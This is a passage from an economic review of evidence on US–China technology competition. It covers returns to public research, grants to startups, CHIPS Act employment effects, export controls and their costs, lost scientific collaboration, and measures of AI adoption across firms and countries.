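Fieldhouse and Mertens then followed TFP for up to 15 years after each change, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, research and share prices. They dated the changes by when Congress provided the money, because companies can react to expected government spending before it happens.

Total factor productivity (TFP) changed little for several years after an increase in civilian research funding, then rose gradually. When a funding increase raised government research capital (the accumulated value of past research) by 1%, TFP was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. The numbers of patents, researchers and doctorates in science and engineering also rose.

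Some of this gain was indirect, because state and local governments also built more schools, universities and roads. After removing the contribution of infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that 1% more government research capital directly raises productivity by about 0.11%, or 0.06% for 1% more civilian research capital. To turn the second figure into a rate of return, divide it by the size of that capital relative to the economy, which averaged 3.9% of GDP:

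return = 0.06 / 0.039 ≈ 1.5, or about 150% a year

An extra dollar of civilian research capital would thus add about $1.50 to annual output, a rough estimate that falls within their own range of 140% to 210%. They conclude that government-funded civilian research accounts for about a fifth of business-sector TFP growth since the war.

This high return warrants some caution because the estimate comes from one country's history, in which a few large episodes matter a great deal. Private research and public infrastructure were also growing fast before productivity slowed in the late 1960s. Controlling for several such influences reduced the estimated effect after 15 years from 0.27% to 0.2%. An unmeasured influence might reduce it further, though even a return a quarter as large would be good.

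For defence research, Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign of a lasting productivity gain within 15 years. They suggest that secrecy limits spillovers and that more of the money goes to development and product improvement, and less to basic research. But their defence estimates vary too much to rule out the gains that Moretti and colleagues found. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who found that military spending raised American productivity in the long run by increasing the share of government spending that went to research.

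NASA received most of the additional dollars in the civilian estimates, followed by NIH, which makes the contrast with Kantor and Whalley harder to explain. The two studies would be consistent if space research benefited the whole country about equally, or if most of the gain came from universities and other agencies whose budgets grew in the same years. Other causes of fast growth in the 1960s may also have inflated the national estimate. Neither study shows which explanation is correct, because the national figures do not isolate NASA's effect and the local figures exclude gains shared by every county.

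### Small grants to young companies

The evidence on startups is more precise because governments make many grants and reject many similar applicants. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied Energy Department grants to small firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those at the top. If there was money for three grants, the third- and fourth-ranked firms were probably about equally good, so a large difference between them afterwards is likely to come from the grant. Luck also affects how any two firms do, but averaging over many competitions removes much of its effect.

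Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that an early grant raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. The grant also increased patents and revenue, and helped firms short of money more than others. The larger grants that followed had almost no measurable effect. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research, notes that almost 40% of the first-stage winners did not apply for the second stage, and that weaker firms were more likely to apply.

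Higher revenue does not by itself mean higher productivity. Howell and Brown found in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* that the grants increased employment and revenue, but also raised the pay of people who already worked at the firm. In AI, where experienced researchers are scarce, a larger share of a subsidy could go to salaries.

The grants seem to work because they provide money, not because they mark a firm as promising. Santoleri et al. reached the same conclusion about a European programme, in which firms that received a quality label without funding did no better. Research on Chinese AI funds, by contrast, suggests that Chinese investors may treat a state fund's choice as useful information about policy. An American grant is a weaker sign of which companies the government will favour later.

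How officials choose projects also matters. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared two kinds of Air Force competition that ran at the same time, again using firms near the cut-off. In one kind, officials specified closely what they wanted. In the other, called open, firms suggested ideas. Winning an open competition led to more military use of a firm's technology. Rivalry may encourage officials to specify more, because they want to match what the rival has.

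### Learning across borders in semiconductors

Chip factories become more efficient with practice, as engineers learn why some chips are faulty. Governments often use this learning to justify subsidies, but its value to a country depends on who learns. If only the subsidised factory learns, its owner already has a reason to invest in the experience. If other domestic firms learn too, a subsidy can raise national productivity. If foreign factories learn, their countries also benefit without helping to pay for the subsidy.

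In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) combined industry data with an economic model to study this learning. In a 2026 version, they report spillovers between countries. The likely channels are suppliers and "fabless" companies, which design chips and hire factories to make them. A fabless company that works with a factory in Taiwan to solve a production problem can bring the solution to a factory in Arizona. The evidence is less direct than Howell's because it relies on a model to separate learning from everything else that makes chips cheaper.

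These spillovers depend on whether firms choose to share their knowledge with foreign partners, and Goldberg and colleagues warn against taking this sharing for granted. Rivalry could therefore reduce one of the main global benefits of chip subsidies while making each government more willing to pay for them.

Goldberg and colleagues also find that China's chip subsidies are not exceptional relative to the size of its market. According to Princeton University's (2025) notes on a talk by Goldberg, Europe has the most recorded policy measures for semiconductors and China ranks fourth, but China ranks first when only national policies are counted. Provinces carry out many of China's national policies, so researchers can easily miss some measures and count others twice.

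### Early results from the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act dates only from 2022, and so far economists can measure its effect on jobs much better than its effect on productivity. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, used county data because records for individual factories were not yet available. They compared 149 counties that already had chip plants with counties that had other high-tech employment, before and after the act. Chip employment rose by about 110 jobs more in the average affected county, or by 180 in a second comparison.

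That adds up to about 15,000 to 16,000 chip jobs nationally, plus 15,000 to 30,000 in related sectors. Dividing the act's $52.7 billion for semiconductors by the total gives $1.1 million to $1.8 million per job. The true cost could be lower because the government had not spent all the money, or higher because the act's tax credit costs extra and construction jobs will end. According to Brookings' *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten and colleagues call the effects modest for the money, although chip factories need few workers and supporters of the act also cared about national security. Evidence on total county employment and GDP was mixed.

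Verhoogen argues in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that the job gains show companies were not simply taking money for what they would have done anyway. The results only partly support this, because ChatGPT appeared a few months after the act passed, and the AI boom may have raised demand for chips more than for other high-tech products. If so, the gains estimated from the comparison would include jobs created by the boom.

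*Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026) found no increase in chip jobs at the largest site, Maricopa County in Arizona, which has about $300 billion in investment commitments through the 2030s. No single county closely resembles Maricopa, so Wu and Liu compared it with a weighted mix of places that had previously followed a similar path. Total employment rose a lot, but few of the new jobs were in manufacturing, and hiring at new chip plants only offset cuts at existing ones. If the new plants are more efficient, the shift of jobs to them could raise productivity without adding jobs, but Wu and Liu didn't measure this.

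### How far the precedents apply to AI

*Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* (Pethokoukis, 2025) reports that in the 1960s the US government spent about 2% of GDP on research and business about 1%. The shares have since switched, and in AI the imbalance is far greater. Stanford HAI estimates that federal AI contracts and grants totaled $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, which is less than private investors put into American AI companies in an average month of 2025. Four companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, mostly on equipment and buildings. That is about 2% of GDP, while NASA's budget peaked at just over 0.7%.

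We therefore cannot use Moretti and colleagues' estimate to predict how much private AI research public money would attract. Suppose the government spends $2 billion a year on AI research and companies spend $200 billion. If the estimate held, $200 million of extra public money would bring in at least $10 billion from companies, which is hard to believe. Public research could still attract private research in AI, but probably on a much smaller scale.

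Howell's results apply best to AI startups that are short of money and need a prototype to attract investors, a very different position from OpenAI's. The high returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found are for government-funded civilian research, much of it basic work at universities and public laboratories. They are a good argument for funding such research in AI, but they do not predict the return on a private data centre. If rivalry moved federal money from civilian science to secret military projects, the country could gain less from its research even if it spent more in total.

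The United States and the Soviet Union also traded very little. Kantor and Whalley's method depended on that separation, so economists could not repeat it with Chinese AI, which uses American chips and builds on published American research. Evidence from rich countries and the chip industry on international spillovers fits the US–China case better than the space race does, but only while companies can still exchange technology. That exchange makes one country's AI spending more likely to raise the other's productivity.

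AI also has far more civilian uses than a lunar lander, so the lack of productivity gains from NASA contracts is weak evidence that AI will disappoint. Whalley noted in the interview that a general-purpose technology such as AI should have larger effects later than at first. The effects of the space race, by contrast, were not much larger by the early 1990s than at first. The NASA study does show that a boom among suppliers can be misleading. Chipmakers and data-centre builders could grow by 50%, as NASA's contractors did, without any productivity gain at the firms around them.

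## Studies of export controls and severed research ties

The United States limits what China can buy and learn from it mainly through export controls and federal investigations that have discouraged American scientists from working with Chinese ones. Economists have studied these restrictions more directly than other parts of the competition because a restriction usually has a start date and a list of the firms or people it covers.

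Export controls can slow technological progress in both countries. Chinese companies learn from the American products they buy, so controls reduce how much they learn. American chipmakers earn less from a better chip if they cannot sell it in China, so they have less reason to develop one. However, Chinese suppliers may win customers that American firms used to serve, which gives them more reason to do research.

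### Knowledge that travels with trade

Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, built a model that includes all of these effects. It covers 23 industries in 17 large economies and the rest of the world. In simplified form, the knowledge an industry gains in a year is a sum over all the industries it learns from, at home and abroad:

new knowledge = sum of (b × s^ν × N)

Here N is the number of new ideas a source industry produces, s is its share of what the learning industry buys, and b measures how easily knowledge passes between the two for reasons other than trade. The elasticity ν sets how strongly knowledge depends on trade. An American export control reduces s for Chinese buyers. It also reduces N in the United States, because American firms earn less profit and so hire fewer researchers.

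Suppose ν is 0.4 and a control halves the share of a Chinese industry's purchases that comes from American electronics firms. Those firms would then supply about 24% less knowledge than before (0.5^0.4 ≈ 0.76). If they had supplied a fifth of the industry's new knowledge, the total would fall by about 5%. The industry would recover some of this loss by buying more from other sources and learning more from them.

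To estimate ν, Ma and colleagues used patent citations as a trace of knowledge passing between countries. They could not simply compare citations with trade, because a country that learns a lot from another may trade more as a result. They therefore looked for changes in trade that had other causes:

- **Growing demand.** If Germany sold machinery to Brazil in 1975 and Brazil's machinery imports from everyone else later tripled, the method predicts that Germany's sales tripled too.
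- **Better aircraft.** Cheaper air freight increased trade most between countries with a short flight but a long sea voyage between them, especially in goods that often travel by air.

Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.3 with one statistical technique and about 0.5 with another. Ma and colleagues used 0.307 for their main results. Halving the trade share weakens the source by 19% at that value and by 30% at the top of the range.

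The equation fits AI less well than it fits machinery. It implies that a source provides no knowledge once trade with it stops, but Chinese engineers can read American research papers and study open-weight models without buying anything. Patent citations also miss much of the practical skill involved in making chips.

### The estimated cost to both countries

Ma and colleagues modeled the controls as a 30% tax on American exports to China in six industries whose goods can have both civilian and military uses. The table compares this with other versions of the policy.

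| American policy towards China | China's real income | US real income |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30% export tax on the six industries | −0.39% | −0.06% |
| The same tax, if technology did not change | −0.03% | −0.01% |
| 100% export tax on the six industries | −0.82% | −0.05% |
| Tariffs and export subsidies chosen to raise US income | +6.49% | +3.95% |
| Tariffs and export taxes chosen to raise US income and lower China's | −1.05% | +1.43% |

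Given the size of the two economies in 2025, the 30% tax would cost China about $78 billion a year and the United States about $18 billion. These losses in the level of income are lasting, but the tax does not change long-run growth, which in this model depends only on population growth.

More than 90% of China's loss comes from slower technological progress, so the result depends heavily on the elasticity. In Chinese electronics, which includes chips, technology falls by 2.2% and research by 1.2%. Chinese research rises in machinery, chemicals and transport equipment, where firms face less American competition, but not enough to make up for the lost knowledge overall. American research falls in all six industries.

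The estimates are a rough guide to the effects of the actual chip controls. The six industries include all chemicals and machinery, whereas the chip controls cover a narrow set of products that are unusually hard to replace. The model uses trade data from 2015 to 2019, before those controls began. Unlike a ban, an export tax also raises revenue for the US government, so a ban that reduced trade by the same amount would cost the United States more.

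Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) revised *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* in June and again found that export controls slow technological progress in both countries. The 0.39% and 0.06% figures come from the November 2025 version.

### Raising American income or lowering China's

If Washington cared only about American income, the model's best policy would be to subsidise US electronics exports to China by 65% rather than restrict them. The larger market would lead American electronics firms to do nearly five times as much research, and China would gain even more than the United States because it would learn from the extra imports.

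Governments are unlikely to subsidise computer sales to a rival. Ma and colleagues find that subsidising production at home is a better option. If the US government can do both, almost all of the electronics export subsidy disappears and American income rises by 11.6%. The main reason to export to China is therefore that it increases American research, which a government can support directly.

If Washington also wants China to be poorer, the best policy in the model taxes many exports, including electronics, at 500%, the highest rate the model allows. Compared with the policy that aims only to raise American income, this one lowers American income by about 2.5 percentage points and leaves China about 7.5 points worse off.

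These figures do not fit the preferences that Ma and colleagues assumed, which give a 1% fall in China's income the same value as a 0.1% rise in America's. By that measure the subsidy policy scores 3.95 − 0.65 = 3.30, and the supposedly better export taxes score only 1.43 + 0.11 = 1.54. Washington would prefer the export taxes only if it valued China's losses more than three times as highly as the paper assumes. The computer search may have missed the best policy. The results still illustrate how a wish to hold China back could change American policy, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

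### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

The US Commerce Department's "Entity List" names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), an event study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines additions to this list and two similar ones. It compares American firms whose Chinese customers were added to a list with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

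After a customer joined a list, the supplier's shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The loss averaged $857 million and totaled $130 billion across all affected suppliers. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and banks tightened lending to them. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests the firms still expected long-term investment to pay off.

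American suppliers cut more ties than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed at least 60% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared that other Chinese firms would pass restricted goods on to listed ones, or would soon be added to the lists. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers in the United States or allied countries.

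The $130 billion is investors' estimate of all future profits lost, not an annual loss of output. At a 5% rate of return, it equals $6.5 billion a year, or about 0.02% of US GDP. Workers' losses would add to this, and any sales that went to other American firms would reduce it.

Lower profits are consistent with the idea that controls reduce the reward for innovation, and so is evidence on tariffs. Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Market Power and Innovation under Trade Shocks*, matched firms to their patents and found that tariff increases in the 2018 trade war reduced innovation. But tariffs also make imported parts more expensive, so this result does not isolate the effect of a smaller market.

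Leading AI chipmakers may have lost less from the controls than these earlier suppliers did. When a chipmaker cannot produce enough to meet demand, it can sell the chips it would have sold to China to American data centres instead. Losing China would hurt much more if the AI boom ended. Even so, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and warned that this would harm innovation.

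Export controls that change often could do more harm than steady ones. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that switching controls on and off gives China periods of legal access while leaving American firms unsure how large their market will be. A firm deciding whether to spend several years developing a chip cannot rely on a licence that the government may withdraw within months.

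### Chinese innovation after the 2007 rule

The best evidence that export controls encourage innovation in China comes from a 2007 US rule, long before the AI chip controls. The rule restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 remaining categories with firms that had imported only products in the dropped ones.

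Affected firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by about 90% relative to those of the comparison firms. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The affected firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. That increase probably started from a low base, since the chance that a supplier applied for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

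The comparison is good but imperfect because officials kept the products with the clearest military uses, which Beijing might have supported more even without the American rule. However, most of the increase in innovation came from firms the state did not own, which makes this explanation less likely.

A firm can do more research and still become less productive. Suppose a firm can no longer import a sensor for 100 yuan, so it spends 10 million yuan developing its own version, which costs 130 yuan to make. Its research spending and patents rise, but it now produces less with the same resources. It gains in the long run only if its version becomes cheaper or better than the import, or if the research leads to other products.

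The 2007 study also seems to conflict with the model of Ma and colleagues, but the two measure different things. In the model, which covers whole industries, Chinese research rises by about 7% in transport equipment, by less than 1% or not at all in four other controlled industries, and falls in electronics. Liu and colleagues compare firms that lost access to a product with firms that did not. If the affected firms hired engineers from the others, research across the industry would have risen by less than 49%.

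*US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, concludes that American pressure appears to be speeding up Chinese innovation. It relies on the New York Fed's study and another that found that controls from 2007 to 2019 on technology with military uses led Chinese firms to produce more high-quality innovations. The evidence from the 2007 rule supports CEPA's conclusion for research effort but much less for advanced chips, because the current controls restrict chipmaking tools as well as chips. Chinese firms therefore lack some of the equipment they need to develop substitutes.

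According to Crosignani and colleagues, Chinese companies on the American lists also found new suppliers. These companies formed more relationships with Chinese firms, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue. For example, Chinese companies bought more chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those exports under American pressure.

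### Chip controls and open-weight models

Chinese laboratories made rapid progress after the chip controls began in October 2022, and many published their models' weights. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that the controls had encouraged this. They counted "forks", which are copies of a software project that developers make to adapt it.

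Forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week around major American policy announcements, or about one extra fork every seven weeks. Forks of projects associated with the United States rose by 0.012. The gap was largest around announcements that directly restricted access to chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

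These patterns do not show that the controls caused the change. ChatGPT's release, less than two months after the October 2022 controls, gave developers everywhere a reason to work on language models. Both governments had also supported open-source AI before the controls, and China's "Internet Plus" plan encouraged open innovation as early as 2015. Chinese companies also had a commercial reason to publish their models, because free models attract developers.

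Efficiency also improved where chips were plentiful. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Any company that pays for computing has a reason to use less of it, so Chinese laboratories would have made some of their efficiency gains even without a chip shortage.

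Export controls can spur efficiency and still slow a laboratory down. If controls cut a Chinese laboratory's supply from 100 chips to 50, and the shortage leads it to a method that gets 40% more work out of each chip, the laboratory can do the work of 70 chips, down from 100. The controls would speed it up only if the new method more than doubled the work per chip.

If the laboratory publishes its method, an American competitor with 500 chips can use it to do work that would otherwise take 700. The two laboratories together can do more than before, even though the Chinese one has fallen further behind. A chip shortage in China could therefore raise world productivity, provided that American researchers would not have found the method soon anyway and Chinese laboratories keep publishing.

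The controls probably pushed Chinese research towards efficiency, but China's overall progress in AI came mostly despite them. DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about the effects of a complete ban, because DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. Jin and colleagues provide better evidence that the results of Chinese research spread. Researchers in both countries, including those at American companies, use or discuss Chinese open models in their papers, though American patents almost never mention these models.

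### Investigations of scientists

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese funding or affiliations. Also in 2018, the NIH began asking universities about undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021, these inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, most with ties to China.

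The effects reached far more people than the NIH investigated. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had collaborators in China to 78,000 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with collaborators in China published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected, and citations to their biomedical papers fell by about 10%. The decline began before the pandemic. In interviews, scientists described losing NIH money, having fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and avoiding new projects with China.

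The scientists with Chinese collaborators made up less than a third of the sample, but their papers had received about 60% of the sample's citations before the investigations. A fall of 8% to 10% in their citations would reduce the total by roughly 5% to 6%. Part of the fall may reflect changes in who cites whom rather than worse research. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that scientists in China had begun to cite American research less often.

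Chinese researchers with American partners lost a similar share of their citations. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, compared researchers in China who had often worked with Americans with those who had often worked with Europeans. Citations to the researchers with American partners fell by 13% relative to the other group, and these researchers did not find equally strong co-authors to replace the Americans. The losses were greatest among the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans had dominated.

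Flynn and colleagues did not find the same decline among China-based researchers, possibly because they studied a wider group, only a minority of whom depended heavily on American partners. Output fell by 8% to 11% among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States. Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, which could reduce American research for much longer than the investigations lasted.

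Most of this evidence comes from the life sciences, but computing seems to have been affected too. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied American scientists and engineers who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues. After 2018, these researchers received 17.5% less federal funding a year than similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were in other countries. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the comparison group. These departures were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing.

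Many of those who stayed changed topics. Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists who changed topics lost less funding in less sensitive fields, but not in sensitive ones such as electronics, and they were generally cited less. Some of the lost funding may also reflect scientists' own choices. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, found that some were considering avoiding federal grants, especially those in engineering and computer science.

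Suspicion of Chinese partners outlasted the China Initiative. SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes an experiment in which 7,154 American scientists judged a research proposal that had already passed expert review. 48% would fund it without conditions when the partner was in Germany, compared with 30% when the partner was in China. Most of the others wanted safeguards, such as a ban on military ties, and few rejected the proposal outright. Rock-Torcivia's *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (June 2026) reported new limits at the NIH and NASA on coauthoring papers with foreign colleagues.

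Citations do not measure productivity, and academic research can take a decade or more to affect it. Some of the lost collaborations may have carried risks of espionage. But studies of American public research found large long-run gains from civilian science, so a lasting loss of good researchers could eventually cost more than the lost chip sales.

### The security case for controls

The US government justifies export controls mainly on security grounds. Advanced chips used to train chatbots can also help design weapons or run surveillance and cyberattacks. When the Commerce Department put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List, it cited the company's links to China's military industry. Export controls can achieve their security goals even if they lower income in both countries.

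CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* defends export controls against the arguments of Marco Macchiavelli, one of the economists behind the New York Fed study. It accepts that controls cost American companies sales, but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more, because China could use foreign technology to reach the frontier sooner, develop its own products and then take markets from American firms. It therefore favors blocking supplies from other countries too. The ASML case supports the argument that controls work better when allies join them, but it does not show that the security benefit exceeds the cost.

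The security case for export controls is weaker when governments use them for other purposes. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that American law limits the controls to genuine national security concerns, yet governments increasingly include them in trade negotiations. If Washington will relax a control for a trade concession, other countries have less reason to believe that the control is essential to security.

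Estimates of lost income omit the value of security, so they cannot settle whether controls are worthwhile, but they can show how much security controls would have to provide. If controls cost the United States 0.06% of its income each year, and a war would cost it 10% of a year's income, the controls would pay for themselves by reducing the annual chance of war by 0.6 percentage points. The required reduction would be smaller if the war were more destructive. None of these studies estimates how controls affect the chance of war. Controls could increase it, since countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting.

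## Surveys, trials and firm data on AI use

Subsidies, research budgets and chip controls mainly affect which country develops AI. Productivity growth also depends on how many firms use it and how much they benefit from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using new technologies has mattered more than inventing them in past contests between great powers.

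### Ding's argument from earlier industrial revolutions

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. A country gains on its rivals if such a technology spreads through its economy faster than through theirs, even if someone else invented it. The more common view is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, describe how Ding tests the two views against history:

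- **Britain in the first industrial revolution.** Ding credits Britain's large class of mechanical and civil engineers with spreading machinery and factories. Trade associations supported these engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.
- **The United States in the late 19th century.** Germany had the star chemists and the leading chemical industry. American firms pulled ahead by spreading machine tools, and by using basic chemical processes in many different industries.
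- **Japan in the 1980s.** Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Japan is the most useful case because the two views predict different outcomes for it. If dominating new industries were enough to overtake the United States, Japan should have done so.

Diffusion also matters for growth because modest gains across much of the economy can outweigh a large gain in one small industry. Suppose one country raises productivity by 50% in an industry that makes up 2% of its economy, while its rival raises it by 10% in industries that make up 60%. National productivity rises by about 1% in the first country and by 6% in its rival.

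Ding thinks the speed of diffusion depends mostly on skills. A country needs a few world-class researchers, but it also needs a great many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology for a bank, a hospital or a factory.

### Whether China is slow to spread technology

China spends heavily on research and produces many papers and patents, but Ding finds it well behind the United States in software engineering skills and in how far businesses have adopted information technology. The Wire China's introduction to an interview with Ding summarizes the conclusion that the United States is better at diffusing key technologies.

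Some later evidence supports this. CSIS notes that relatively few Chinese businesses use cloud computing, which makes it harder to upgrade software across many firms. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but Sheehan cites a description from a few months later that called this adoption "shallow, narrow, and slow". That description appeared in Ding's own newsletter, ChinAI, so it is not independent support. Beijing can push state companies to adopt AI more easily than other firms, but Sheehan notes that they are not known for technical talent.

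China does lead in factory robots, with 2,027,200 in operation in 2024 compared with 393,700 in the United States. China also has far more factory workers, so the gap per worker is smaller, and many robots only repeat programmed movements. Still, installing two million robots shows that China can spread some technologies quickly. It may be better at spreading equipment that factories can buy ready-made than software that each firm has to adapt.

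Daniel Drezner argues that Ding's theory identifies general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. If green energy turned out to matter more than AI, a country might need different skills and institutions to benefit. The first objection is less of a worry for AI now that firms in so many industries use it. Drezner also points out that the gains can take decades to arrive, which is longer than most politicians plan for. Because of this delay, neither country's recent growth can confirm or refute the theory.

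Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want a clearer account of which institutions spread technology well. If researchers call a country's training system effective because the technology spread there, the argument is circular. They also think Ding pays too little attention to dependence on other countries and to governments that block diffusion, as the Trump administration has tried to do with renewable energy. Dependence is particularly relevant to AI because a Chinese factory may have the engineers to use a model but lack the chips to run it, while an American company can build its service on a Chinese model.

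David Kang thinks China is likely to catch up with the United States, whereas Japan never was. Population is one reason to take this seriously. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it needed twice the output per person to match American GDP. China, with about four times as many people, needs only a quarter of American output per person. Japan's failure to overtake is therefore weak evidence about diffusion on its own. The American productivity boom of the 1990s is better evidence for Ding's argument because it does not depend on population.

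### What surveys of AI use count

CSIS compares three surveys, one by the software company SAS with the research firm Coleman Parkes, one by the consultancy McKinsey and one by Microsoft. Each survey produced a different result on which country uses AI more.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
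| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI at work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Surveys of AI use disagree partly because they word the question differently. A company can truthfully say it uses AI even if only a few employees are trying out a chatbot. A SAS survey found that more Chinese than American organisations were using generative AI, but slightly more American ones had fully implemented it.

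In a McKinsey survey cited by CSIS, 25% of respondents in Greater China used AI regularly for work, compared with 15% in North America. Another 31% in Greater China and 42% in North America used it both for work and privately. These figures add up to exactly 56% and 57%, so the 25% and 15% are probably people who used AI only for work. If so, use at work was about equal in the two regions, and North Americans were more likely to use AI privately too.

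Microsoft's percentages measure AI use by people rather than firms, and imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. The number of users matters to a company selling AI, but the percentage matters more for productivity. Microsoft may also have less data on AI use in China, where many people use AI through domestic phone apps.

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how much use counts, so a survey that separates light from heavy use is more informative. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes a late-2025 European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms. About 71% used AI at least occasionally, 38% used it moderately or significantly, and only 7% used it significantly. The firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier to wider use, which fits Ding's emphasis on ordinary engineers.

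Firm size also affects estimates of AI use, because large firms are more likely to use it. Suppose a country has 10 large firms that employ half its workers and 90 small firms that employ the other half. If eight of the large firms and nine of the small ones use AI, then 17% of firms use it, and those firms employ about 45% of workers. A survey that mostly reaches large companies will produce a figure closer to 80%.

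Official Chinese figures may overstate AI use. Officials who want to meet the AI Plus target of more than 70% penetration by 2027 have good reason to count a factory as an AI user as soon as it installs anything with AI in it.

The three surveys are also dated, since they came out before most of the coding agents and open-weight models of 2026. A US think tank's 2026 survey of 1,181 Chinese and American firms had results that favoured China in robotics and manufacturing. AI use may well be higher in American offices and Chinese factories than in their counterparts, and an economy-wide average would hide both differences.

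### Tokens and downloads

Usage records don't depend on what people mean by "using" AI. Chinese public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, which is about 2,700 tokens, or a few pages of text, a day for each of China's 1.1 billion internet users.

Such an average is a poor measure of how many firms benefit. A software developer whose AI agent uses 10 million tokens a day accounts for as many tokens as 3,700 average people. Token counts therefore rise fastest where a few heavy users run agents, and longer answers raise the count even when they are no better. Public-cloud figures also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

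Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in March 2026, according to Leia Wang. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated testing system may download the same model every night. The 41% is also a share of the open-weight market only, and most of the best American models are not available for download.

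Chinese models have a large share of use on OpenRouter, but that share is also unrepresentative, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, often to save money. A bank that contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic does not appear in the figures. These records are good evidence that people outside China want cheap Chinese models, but they do not show what those people produce with them.

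### A company that doubled its code changes

Software development provides the most detailed evidence on output, because companies record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product.

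The company reached the target in ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI was probably not responsible for all of this. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up over months of use. The later gains are less certain, because productive developers also tend to use AI more. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically clear. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

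The developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features rose faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures do not measure how much the additional code was worth to customers.

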